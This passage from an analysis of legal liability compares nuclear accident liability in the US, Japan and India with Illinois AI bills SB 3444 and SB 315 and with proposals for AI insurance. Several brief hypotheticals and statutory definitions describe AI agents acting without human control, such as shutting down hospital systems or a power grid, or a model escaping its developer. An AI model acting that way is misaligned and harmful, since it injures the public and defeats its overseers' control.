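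The defenders therefore have a good case that the pool helps victims of many accidents, especially at plants whose owners have few other assets. The advance payments after Three Mile Island also suggest that the first money would arrive quickly. But both points support the pool more than the cap.

Critics of the Act include free-market groups as well as opponents of nuclear power. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, wants Congress to repeal it so that private companies would take over both insurance and safety regulation. Heyes did not go that far, but he thought supporters of the cap should have to justify it. He wrote that protecting a new industry was a coherent reason in the 1950s, but that nuclear power was no longer new by 2002. Vice President Dick Cheney had warned that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the Act. Heyes answered that this might be true but did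 not show that the plants were worth building. The sponsors of the 2024 extension did offer such a reason. The office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito credited the Act with enabling carbon-free power and said it helps developers of new reactors get private insurance.

If the cap is worth only $600,000 a year to a reactor, it is odd that companies treat it as a condition of building one. Heyes suspected that the industry's lobbyists thought the subsidy was large, because they worked so hard to keep it. Another explanation is that a company may refuse to risk ruin even when the expected loss is small, and an insurer that cannot estimate the odds will charge much more than the expected loss, if it sells the cover at all. People who live near a reactor might feel the same way about a small chance of losing their homes, and an estimate of the expected loss does not include what they would want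 in return for bearing that risk.

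## Nuclear liability without a cap in Japan and with supplier liability in India

All the estimates of what the American cap is worth compare it with a system in which somebody owes the full damage. Japan has had such a system since 1961, and the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 did far more damage than the company responsible could pay for. India capped the operator's liability but in 2010 exposed manufacturers to liability from which most other countries protect them. The two cases offer some evidence on whether companies would build reactors on less generous terms, a question Congress never had to answer.

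### Japan's 1961 law

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961, English text from OECD NEA) aims to protect victims and help the nuclear industry develop, as the Price-Anderson Act does. A reactor's operator must pay for nuclear damage even if it was careful, and nobody else is liable. The operator can recover money from a supplier only if the supplier caused the damage deliberately or agreed in a contract to pay. The law does not cap the operator's liability, a choice few countries have made, according to OECD NEA (2019).

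The operator owes nothing, however, if the cause was an insurrection or "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character." The government must then take "necessary measures" to help the victims. Since an enormous earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, this exception could have freed the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), from all liability, but the government judged that it did not apply.

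Before running a reactor, an operator must arrange 120 billion yen (about $750 million) of cover for each site. This combines private insurance with an indemnity that the government sells for losses the insurance excludes. If the damage exceeds that amount, the government must give the operator the aid it needs to pay, but only when the government "deems it necessary" and the Diet, Japan's parliament, authorizes the money.

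Japan's promise of aid is about as vague as the one Congress made in 1975, but the American promise concerns damage that no company owes. In Japan the operator is still liable for all the damage, and the state decides whether to help. At the time of the accident, the operator's liability had no end date, but the indemnity and the promise of aid covered only activities that began by the end of 2019. The Diet therefore had to renew them periodically, much as Congress renews the Price-Anderson Act.

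### Who paid after Fukushima

The tsunami knocked out the plant's power supply, and the fuel melted in three reactors. TEPCO eventually collected 188.9 billion yen under its government indemnity, according to TEPCO (2026). That is more than the required 120 billion yen, presumably because the requirement applies to each site and TEPCO had two plants in Fukushima, but it is less than 2 percent of the compensation TEPCO now expects to pay. All of TEPCO's shares had been worth a little over 3 trillion yen before the accident, so the company was judgment-proof for most of what it owed.

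In August 2011 the Diet created a public body to provide money for compensation. Japanese Law Translation's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011) states its purpose as prompt compensation and the smooth running of the nuclear business. The Diet therefore meant to keep TEPCO operating. In 2012 the new body paid 1 trillion yen for TEPCO shares that gave it a majority of the votes. TEPCO avoided bankruptcy, and its lenders avoided the losses that bankruptcy would probably have caused.

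Japan's Board of Audit reviewed the arrangement in November 2026. Its findings appear in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). By the end of March 2026, TEPCO had paid 11.68 trillion yen in compensation. About 7.94 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and 3.74 trillion to public authorities for removing and storing contaminated soil. TEPCO expects the total to reach 13.76 trillion yen, up from the 12.32 trillion it predicted in 2021, and the auditors think it will keep rising.

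Almost all of this money has come through the state. The government has given the compensation body special bonds worth up to 15.4 trillion yen. When TEPCO needs money for victims, the body cashes some of the bonds and gives TEPCO the proceeds as a grant. The government raises the cash by borrowing from banks for a year at a time.

TEPCO does not repay the grants directly. Together, the nuclear operators pay the compensation body 194.6 billion yen a year, of which TEPCO's share is 67.5 billion. TEPCO also makes a special payment that varies with its finances. It paid nothing for fiscal 2022, when it made a loss, and 230 billion yen for fiscal 2023. The body is supposed to sell its TEPCO shares eventually, at a profit of 4 trillion yen, but it has not sold any. Up to and including its payment for fiscal 2024, the body had returned 3.58 trillion yen to the Treasury, and it had another 7.92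 trillion to return for money already spent.

The auditors calculated how long it would take to recover the full 15.4 trillion yen:

| Assumption | TEPCO's special payment per year | Profit on TEPCO shares | Recovery ends (fiscal year) | TEPCO's total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets | 50 billion yen, then 100 billion from 2033 | 4 trillion yen | 2050 | 5.14 trillion yen |
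| Special payment stays at its 2025 level | 40 billion yen | 4 trillion yen | 2054 | 4.53 trillion yen |
| Share price stays at its 2025 average | 50 billion yen, then 100 billion from 2033 | 1.05 trillion yen | 2059 | 6.58 trillion yen |
| Both stay at their 2025 levels | 40 billion yen | 1.05 trillion yen | 2065 | 5.63 trillion yen |

Even if everything goes to plan, TEPCO's contributions will cover only a third of the total, and the share sales about a quarter. Most of the rest would come from the other nuclear operators, which did not cause the accident, and from public money set aside for soil storage. In effect, the Diet created an industry pool like the American one, but only after the accident.

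Taxpayers also pay the interest on the government's borrowing. The Japan Times (2013) reported that the Board of Audit expected it to take up to 31 years to recover 5 trillion yen of aid, with interest totaling 79.4 billion yen. Japanese interest rates were close to zero for most of the following decade, which kept the cost down. At the average rate of March 2026, just under 1.3 percent, the interest would be 101.9 billion yen in a single year. The recovery dates in the table do not account for this interest.

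### How the American fund would have compared

TEPCO's estimate of 13.76 trillion yen is about $86 billion at the April 2026 rate of 159.49 yen to the dollar, given in Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). The American pool of about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor would cover 19 percent of it. The $47.8 billion cap for three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, would cover 55 percent.

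These percentages depend on the yen, which was weak in 2026. At the exchange rate that Fortune (2022) used, the estimate would be about $100 billion. The percentages also depend on what counts as damage to the public. Without soil removal and storage, TEPCO's estimate falls to $53 billion, which is still above the three-reactor cap. None of these figures includes dismantling the ruined plant, which the auditors estimate will cost at least 5.8 trillion yen.

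Unlimited liability did not keep the loss off the public. TEPCO could not pay, so the state advanced the money and may wait until the 2060s to get it back. The victims depended on a political decision, as American victims would for any damage above the cap. But Japanese legislators were deciding how to finance a debt that already existed, and inaction would not have reduced the victims' claims.

The claims could also grow. In December 2022, after group lawsuits produced final judgments against TEPCO, a government panel widened its guidelines on compensation for mental distress. TEPCO then paid another 348 billion yen to about 1.37 million people, roughly $1,600 each. If an American-style cap had applied and earlier claims had already used it up, the wider guidelines would only have redivided a fixed fund, unless Congress added money.

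In September 2026, fifteen years after the Fukushima accident, a court in Osaka awarded 103 plaintiffs a total of about 90 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The court held TEPCO responsible without asking whether it had been negligent. It rejected the claim against the government because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that the accident might well have happened even if regulators had used their powers. The state is therefore financing the compensation without being legally liable for any of it.

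TEPCO's shareholders lost heavily. The shares traded above 2,000 yen just before the accident and averaged 614.9 yen in fiscal 2025, a fall of about 70 percent. They would probably be worthless if the state had not stepped in. An American utility's liability to third parties would have been limited to its insurance and its share of the pool.

### The suit against TEPCO's managers

Unlimited liability does not seem to have made TEPCO unusually careful. A group of 48 shareholders sued on the company's behalf, arguing that its managers had been careless. Any damages would have gone to TEPCO. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that the managers had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. It ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion, of which no individual could have paid more than a tiny fraction.

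The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on June 6, 2025. The dispute was about a 2002 government earthquake assessment that pointed to a possible tsunami of more than 15 meters. The court decided that the managers could not have foreseen the wave that struck the plant, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court also dismissed the shareholders' request to raise the damages to 22 trillion yen. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, TerraDaily reported. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had finalized the acquittal of two former executives in the only criminal trial over the accident.

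If the High Court is right, no liability rule could have made the managers prepare for this tsunami, because a company has no reason to guard against an accident it cannot foresee. If the District Court is right, the managers had the warning, and the company's unlimited liability did not make them act on it. Japan's experience therefore gives little support to the idea that removing a cap makes operators careful. It doesn't show that a cap is harmless either, because TEPCO could lose no more than it owned, which gave its managers much the same incentive as those of any other judgment-proof firm.

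### Supplier liability in India

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Union Carbide settled India's claims in 1989 for $470 million, which many Indians thought was far too little. In June 2010, while Parliament was considering a nuclear liability bill, a court in Bhopal convicted some of the subsidiary's Indian managers and sentenced them to two years in prison. The outcry over the sentences made it very hard to defend a bill that protected foreign companies.

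The Congress-led government wanted the bill so that American and French companies could sell reactors to India under recent agreements. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, and the left-wing parties said that foreign suppliers would escape responsibility for defective equipment and that the liability limit was too low. The government needed their votes, so it tripled the operator's cap to 1,500 crore rupees (15 billion rupees, or about $170 million at late-2025 exchange rates) and accepted a stronger clause on suppliers.

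The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 still required victims to claim from the operator. According to PRS Legislative Research, the operator could then recover what it had paid from a supplier if a contract provided for it, if the accident resulted from defective equipment or materials, or if it resulted from an act intended to cause damage. Allowing recovery for defects departed from the usual international rule. It was easy to defend in India because only state companies could operate power reactors, so taxpayers would otherwise have paid for an accident caused by a foreign manufacturer's faulty valve.

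American and French reactor sales then stalled. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls suppliers' "open ended liability" a key reason for foreign companies' reluctance. An operator could recover from a supplier only what it had paid, which the Act capped at 1,500 crore, so suppliers were probably more worried about another clause, which preserved claims under other Indian laws. Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, explains that victims might have been able to sue the operator under those laws for more than the cap. Suppliers may have feared that the operator would pass those damages on to them, or that victims would sue them directly.

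India exposed nuclear suppliers to liability, which is roughly what Congress had declined to do in 1957 when General Electric threatened to stop work, and American and French manufacturers stayed out of the Indian market for fifteen years.

Liability was probably not the only reason. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the French state had to rescue the French reactor builder Areva. Russia's state nuclear company went on building reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India. India also kept building reactors of its own design and had 21 of them operating by early 2026, though its total nuclear capacity was still only about 9 gigawatts.

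Comparing the two countries helps separate the effects of the liability cap and the supplier protection that Congress adopted together in 1957. Japan protected suppliers without capping liability, and its utilities had 54 reactors by 2011. American and French companies sold no reactors to India, which had a cap but exposed suppliers to liability. This suggests that manufacturers care mainly about their own protection, which a legislature can give them without limiting what victims may collect from the operator.

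This evidence comes from only two countries, and Japan's utilities had advantages that an American company might lack. They were regional monopolies with fairly secure incomes, and the 1961 law gave them reason to hope for state aid. Still, Japan is good evidence against the claim that private companies will never build reactors without a liability cap.

### What the SHANTI Act changed

India's Parliament replaced the 2010 law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. The Act permits private Indian companies to own and operate reactors. It lets an operator recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or the supplier intended the damage. It also drops the clauses that preserved claims under other laws. The Act takes effect when the government brings it into force, which it had not done when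 Mondaq published a law firm's summary.

The operator's cap now depends on the size of the reactor and ranges from 100 crore to 3,000 crore rupees, or about $11 million to $330 million. The cap has doubled for the largest reactors but could fall by as much as 93 percent for small ones. The central government pays above the operator's cap, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several major currencies), or about $410 million. This ceiling is about 0.5 percent of TEPCO's estimate for Fukushima. Energetica India's *India’s SHANTI Act* adds that the government can change it.

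By 2025 the parties had switched positions. The BJP, which had demanded supplier liability in 2010, was now in government and removed it. It argued that India could not reach its goal of 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047 without private and foreign companies. ThePrint (2025) reported that the old recourse rule had been a "big stumbling block" for these companies. Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible, told Parliament that lower caps would encourage small reactors and that victims would still be compensated because the government would pay above the operator's limit.

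Opposition members, including those from the Congress party, answered that suppliers would no longer have to pay for faulty equipment and that the caps were tiny compared with the possible damage. They wanted a parliamentary committee to study the bill first, but it passed both houses within a few days of its introduction. Shukla (2026) questions whether the new law puts victims first or mainly shifts risk away from suppliers and the state to attract private investment.

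*Shared Liability* (Rathore 2026) argues that the old clause gave suppliers a reason to make safer equipment because they knew they might have to pay. Sharma notes that an operator can still bargain for the same right of recourse in its contract. But an operator has little reason to bargain hard, because it will owe at most $330 million for an accident and a supplier may charge more for a reactor if it has to accept the liability. Parliament also added penalties for safety violations and gave the nuclear regulator statutory status, so India now relies more on regulation to keep suppliers careful.

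### The international model and people across a border

The common model, which caps liability and channels it to the operator, comes from two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. The treaties also limit the time for making claims (Vasquez Maignan, 2012). Japan followed most of this model without joining either treaty. India's new law brings it close to a later agreement, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, whose members also contribute to a shared fund.

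A liability cap can also bind people who have no vote in the country that set it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a paper on harm from AI that draws on nuclear liability, argues that national liability systems are poorly suited to damage that crosses borders. India's 2010 law, for example, mainly covered damage in India and its waters, so it gave no claim to someone in Sri Lanka harmed by an accident at the Kudankulam plant, which is much closer to Sri Lanka than to Delhi.

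The treaties let residents of one member state claim compensation from an operator in another. They must usually claim in the courts of the country where the accident happened, under a limit set by that country's legislature, but their own government at least agreed to the treaty for them. People in countries outside the treaties may have no claim. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention when Chernobyl exploded, and it paid nothing to farmers elsewhere in Europe whose milk and livestock were contaminated by the fallout.

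## The Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for mass harm

In 2026 the Illinois Senate considered a bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits more completely than the Price-Anderson Act protects reactor owners. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill, Senate Bill 3444, in February. A company that met certain conditions would have owed victims nothing if its AI model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The Senate never voted on the bill, and in July Illinois enacted a different AI law without the liability shield.

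### What the bill covered

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applied to developers of "frontier models," meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. That would probably have included OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Wired's reporting, as summarized in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

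A "critical harm" had to reach one of the two thresholds and happen in one of two ways. Either somebody created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or the model acted "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An AI agent that shut down hospital computers on its own might have qualified, if enough patients died. An attack with ordinary explosives that a person planned using a model would not have qualified, so the bill would not have shielded the developer from the victims' lawsuits.

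Because of its thresholds, SB 3444 might have let a developer pay less for a worse accident. Suppose a careless developer's agent destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody. The developer could have owed the full amount, but if the agent had destroyed $1.1 billion, the developer could have owed nothing. A liability cap limits what a company pays for a very bad accident, but doesn't reduce it below what the company would pay for a moderately bad one.

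A developer would have lost the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is harder to prove than negligence. The bill would therefore have mattered most to developers that were careless but not reckless, and it would also have blocked any claim based on strict liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities usually have to pay regardless of their state of mind, and thought the bill set the bar very low.

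The developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The protocol summarized how the developer tested for critical harms, what it might do if a model crossed a danger threshold, and how it guarded its unreleased models against theft. The report, published with each new model, summarized the test results and the steps taken in response. The developer could redact trade secrets from both documents, and could skip both for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

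The bill required publication only from developers that wanted the liability shield. A company willing to face lawsuits without the shield could ignore the bill entirely.

### Whether anyone would have checked

No agency would have reviewed the protocol, approved it or inspected the developer. The protocol would have had to state whether the developer used outside experts to assess its models, but the bill did not require the developer to use them.

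After a disaster, victims could presumably have asked a court to decide whether the developer had met the conditions. The bill required a developer to have "adhered to" its protocol, which a court can test. But that requirement applied only to the period before the model's release. A developer that promised to monitor its model for dangerous use, then stopped a month after release, might still have kept its protection from liability.

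A developer with a similar protocol would also have counted as complying if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or if it signed an agreement that let a federal agency study its models. The agency would have evaluated the models, but they did not have to pass. A developer that chose the federal route had to certify to the Illinois Attorney General that the agreement existed. This was the only filing the bill required. A false certification would have violated the Act, but the bill set no penalty for it.

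In practice, then, developers would have declared their own compliance, and nobody would have had to examine it until after a catastrophe.

### How the shield compares with Price-Anderson

| | Price-Anderson Act, large reactors today | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Where protection starts | Above about $16.3 billion for one reactor | At the first dollar of a critical harm |
| Compulsory insurance | $500 million per site | None |
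| Compensation fund | Retrospective premiums from every large reactor | None |
| License | Required before a reactor can run | None |
| Legal defenses | Companies waive the main ones after a serious accident | Developers gain a new one |
| Promise to victims | Congress must consider a plan to pay them in full | None |
| Expiry | Authority to cover new reactors ends in 2065 | No date; ends if overlapping federal rules appear |

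The bill would have ended the shield if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. This shows that the drafters saw the shield as a stopgap, but the clause is a poor substitute for an expiry date. If the federal government did not act, the shield would have lasted indefinitely, and nothing would have made Illinois legislators reconsider it. The clause also did not specify who would decide whether a federal rule overlapped. A federal law that covered safety testing but not liability could have ended the shield, leaving developers with new duties and no protection.

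The most important difference is that the Illinois bill has no compensation fund. Victims under Price-Anderson bear only the damage above the liability cap, but a liability shield is in effect a cap of zero, so victims bear the whole loss.

Each hypothetical case involves a $5 billion accident. In the AI case, the developer was careless but not reckless and had published its documents. In the nuclear cases, the accident happens at a site with one large reactor.

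| Rule | Developer, or the site's insurers | Other reactor owners and the operator, through the pool | Government | Left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law, if victims win and the developer can pay | $5 billion | None | None | $0 |
| SB 3444 | $0 | None | None | $5 billion |
| Price-Anderson in 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $4.44 billion |
| Price-Anderson today | $500 million | $4.5 billion | None | $0 |

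Today reactor owners would pay about $47 million per reactor, spread over two years because of the annual limit. If the damage were $20 billion instead, the fund would run out and victims would depend on Congress for about $3.7 billion. Under SB 3444, victims would bear the full $20 billion themselves. Even the 1957 Act, which would have paid victims of the smaller accident only 11 cents per dollar of damage, gave them more than the Illinois bill would.

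The table somewhat overstates what victims would have lost. SB 3444 protected only the developer, so victims could still have sued a company that had deployed the AI agent, or the person who made the weapon. Some victims would have had their own insurance. But a terrorist is unlikely to have $5 billion, and the bill did not require anyone else to carry insurance. SB 3444 therefore protected what might have been the only defendant able to pay, whereas Price-Anderson channels claims to a defendant with financial backing.

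It is also unclear how much the victims' claim against the developer would have been worth without the shield. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that the law has not settled whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. A developer could argue that the criminal who misused its model was the real cause. If victims had a one-in-five chance of winning $5 billion, their claim was worth $1 billion on average, and they would have lost that under the shield and received nothing in return.

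The Supreme Court argued in *Duke Power* that the utility's own assets would have covered little of the damage, but that argument would not apply to the largest AI developers. In May 2026, while SB 3444 was still before the Senate, Anthropic was reportedly about to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* A $5 billion judgment would have been about 0.6 percent of that valuation. A smaller company that had spent just over $100 million on computing might well have had too few assets to pay a judgment. In that case, the shield would have saved it little, and insurance would have done more for its victims.

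By Shavell's reasoning, the shield would also have made developers less careful. They would have lost nothing in court over a shielded accident, so liability would have given them no reason to do more than publish their documents and avoid recklessness. They have other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as their reputations and the near certainty of harsh regulation afterwards, but SB 3444 did not create a regulator with powers like those of the nuclear regulator, which can close a reactor.

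### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI supported the bill, which Cunningham had described as the company's initiative. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified in favor. According to PPC Land, she argued that inconsistent state rules would create friction without making anyone much safer, and that state laws are useful when they lead toward a federal system. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology.

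Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told Munis that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The phrase exaggerates a little, since the bill did not affect claims for smaller harms or reckless conduct. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to widen developers' liability, objected that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for the most extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

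Opponents also cited a poll by the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that was backing a rival bill. Scott Wisor, its policy director, said the group had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and 90 percent were opposed. As Wisor described it, the question did not mention the bill's conditions, so the result is weak evidence about SB 3444 itself. Support might have been higher if people had been told that companies must publish safety plans in return. Still, such broad opposition to the general idea makes it hard to argue that the public had accepted this risk.

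There is a better argument for the shield than the one OpenAI made. Nobody can estimate the damage a frontier model might do, and a developer has limited control over strangers who use its product. Fear of a ruinous judgment might keep developers from releasing useful models, much as it kept companies from building reactors in the 1950s. If so, a state might reasonably reduce developers' liability in exchange for openness about testing.

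But unlike the reactor makers of 1957, AI developers were already selling frontier models in Illinois without a shield. California law already required the largest of them to publish safety frameworks, and SB 3444 treated compliance with another state's similar requirements as compliance with its own, so a developer that obeyed California's law could probably have had the Illinois shield without doing anything new. Illinois would have given up its residents' claims in exchange for disclosures they could already read on a company's website.

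Senator Cunningham himself seems to have had doubts. In April he wrote to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. Niedermeyer told the Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," as Transformer reported. Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it moved toward common national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the shield for an endorsement.

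This explanation is hard to accept in full. The April testimony focused on harmonization, so Niedermeyer may have described the company's motive accurately, but the shield was the bill's main provision. Without it, SB 3444 would only have described two reports that nobody had to publish. OpenAI's later endorsement of a bill with stricter requirements, which Anthropic also supported, is more persuasive evidence that its position changed.

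The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, after extending the deadline for action several times. The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), records no vote.

### The law that Illinois passed instead

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July. The act deals with much the same disasters as SB 3444, but it sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also covers a model that escapes its developer's control. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

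From 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to check that they do. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but cannot have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

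California and New York have no equivalent to the annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The firm also says that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law gives victims no right to sue over a violation, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. They keep whatever claims ordinary tort law gives them, and an audit that found a developer ignoring its own framework could help them prove carelessness.

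At the signing, Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" avoid accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, Capitol News Illinois reported. The new law addresses this problem better than SB 3444 does, but it creates no fund and requires no insurance. A $1 million penalty is 0.02 percent of a $5 billion loss, and it would not compensate anyone.

The law also lets the developer decide how much danger is tolerable. Each company defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become a catastrophic risk and chooses the precautions to take. The auditor then checks whether the company followed its framework, so a company can no longer publish a plan and quietly drop it. But nobody acting for the public has to find the remaining risk acceptable before a model is released, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must before it licenses a reactor.

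### Milder limits on liability

Even if Illinois had passed the bill, it might not have protected developers from claims by people hurt in other states. A state can change its own tort law, but courts often apply the law of the place where people were hurt. If a model had helped to cause an epidemic across the Midwest, victims in Indiana could probably still have sued under Indiana law. A developer that wanted dependable protection would have needed Congress to pass a federal law.

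In a nonbinding framework for federal AI legislation, published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development and to stop states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. The second provision might block a victim's claim for damages, depending on how Congress wrote it, since a court award can be compensation rather than a penalty. If it did, it would be broader than SB 3444 in applying to misuse on any scale, but narrower in not covering harm that a model caused on its own.

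By October the administration was placing more weight on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were arguing that existing liability laws would make AI safer than new rules would, Eastland reported. Relying on lawsuits instead of safety rules is difficult to combine with a broad exemption for misuse, which would remove the lawsuits most likely to follow a biological attack. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would go further than existing law and make developers easier to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

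California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a different approach in its early form. The state would have authorized private organizations to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. An outsider would at least have examined the model before it harmed anyone. However, developers could have chosen among certifiers, and a lenient one might have attracted the most business. Honest certification would have made accidents less likely, but victims of a certified model would have had no fund to compensate them.

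In the spring of 2026, Connecticut's legislature approved a more modest bill, HB 5222, which would create a voluntary pilot program in which "Independent Verification Organizations" assess AI systems, Transformer reported. The pilot could show whether outside reviewers can reliably tell careful developers from careless ones, which a legislature ought to know before it offers legal protection in return for a good review. Insurers would need to make the same distinction to set fair premiums. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever, thought compulsory insurance would be a decent step because it would push insurers to work out what the risks are.

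## Proposals for compulsory AI insurance with a government backstop

Compulsory AI insurance only works if insurers are willing to sell it. More than 60 American insurers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from standard business policies, and regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April 2026. These figures come from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed one of the paper's main recommendations, paid for the research.

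Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. W.R. Berkley's wording, among the broadest, would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit.

Most existing policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in this "silent" coverage, which nobody has priced. A business with silent coverage may not learn whether it is insured until it makes a claim. In February 2026, for example, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction.

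AI-specific policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. In a December 2025 study, Trout found that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, insurers would probably owe nothing.

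Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that paid $100,000 for a model that year and lost $10 million because of it could usually recover no more than 1 percent of its loss. But people who are not party to the contract can still sue OpenAI if the model harms them.

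### Why generative AI is hard to insure

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses: whether they are random, how large the worst could be, how large the average is, how often they occur, and whether the insurer knows enough about the customer. Two concern the market: whether customers will pay an adequate premium and accept the limits on coverage. The last two are whether public policy and the law allow the insurance.

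The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025. It found that AI failed three, was under strain on five and passed one. CSIS describes the three failures as the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information, although its own summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

The maximum loss is a problem because insurers rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will have to pay more than $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the customers use the same AI model and a defect hits them together, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it will owe $10 billion about once a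 century. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so simultaneous losses are a real concern.

The average loss is hard to estimate because similar errors have had very different costs. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Another company sued Google for $110 million, alleging that Google's search summaries contained false statements about it.

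Insurers also cannot easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully it uses them. If they charge everyone the same price, careful customers may leave and the riskiest will stay. The most capable models are even harder to judge. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software, so most insurers could not test it. AI also changes quickly. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase over a one-year policy.

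### Trout's nuclear model for AI developers

Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that AI developers should have much the same liability as reactor owners. Trout limited the plan to "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the weapon or infrastructure involved.

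For such an event, the developer's liability would be:

- **Strict.** The main defenses left to the developer would be that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit the damage.
- **Exclusive.** Victims could not sue the companies that used the model. This would reverse the effect of today's contracts and concentrate the available insurance on a few developers.
- **Limited.** The law would cap what the developer owed, and require it to carry insurance.

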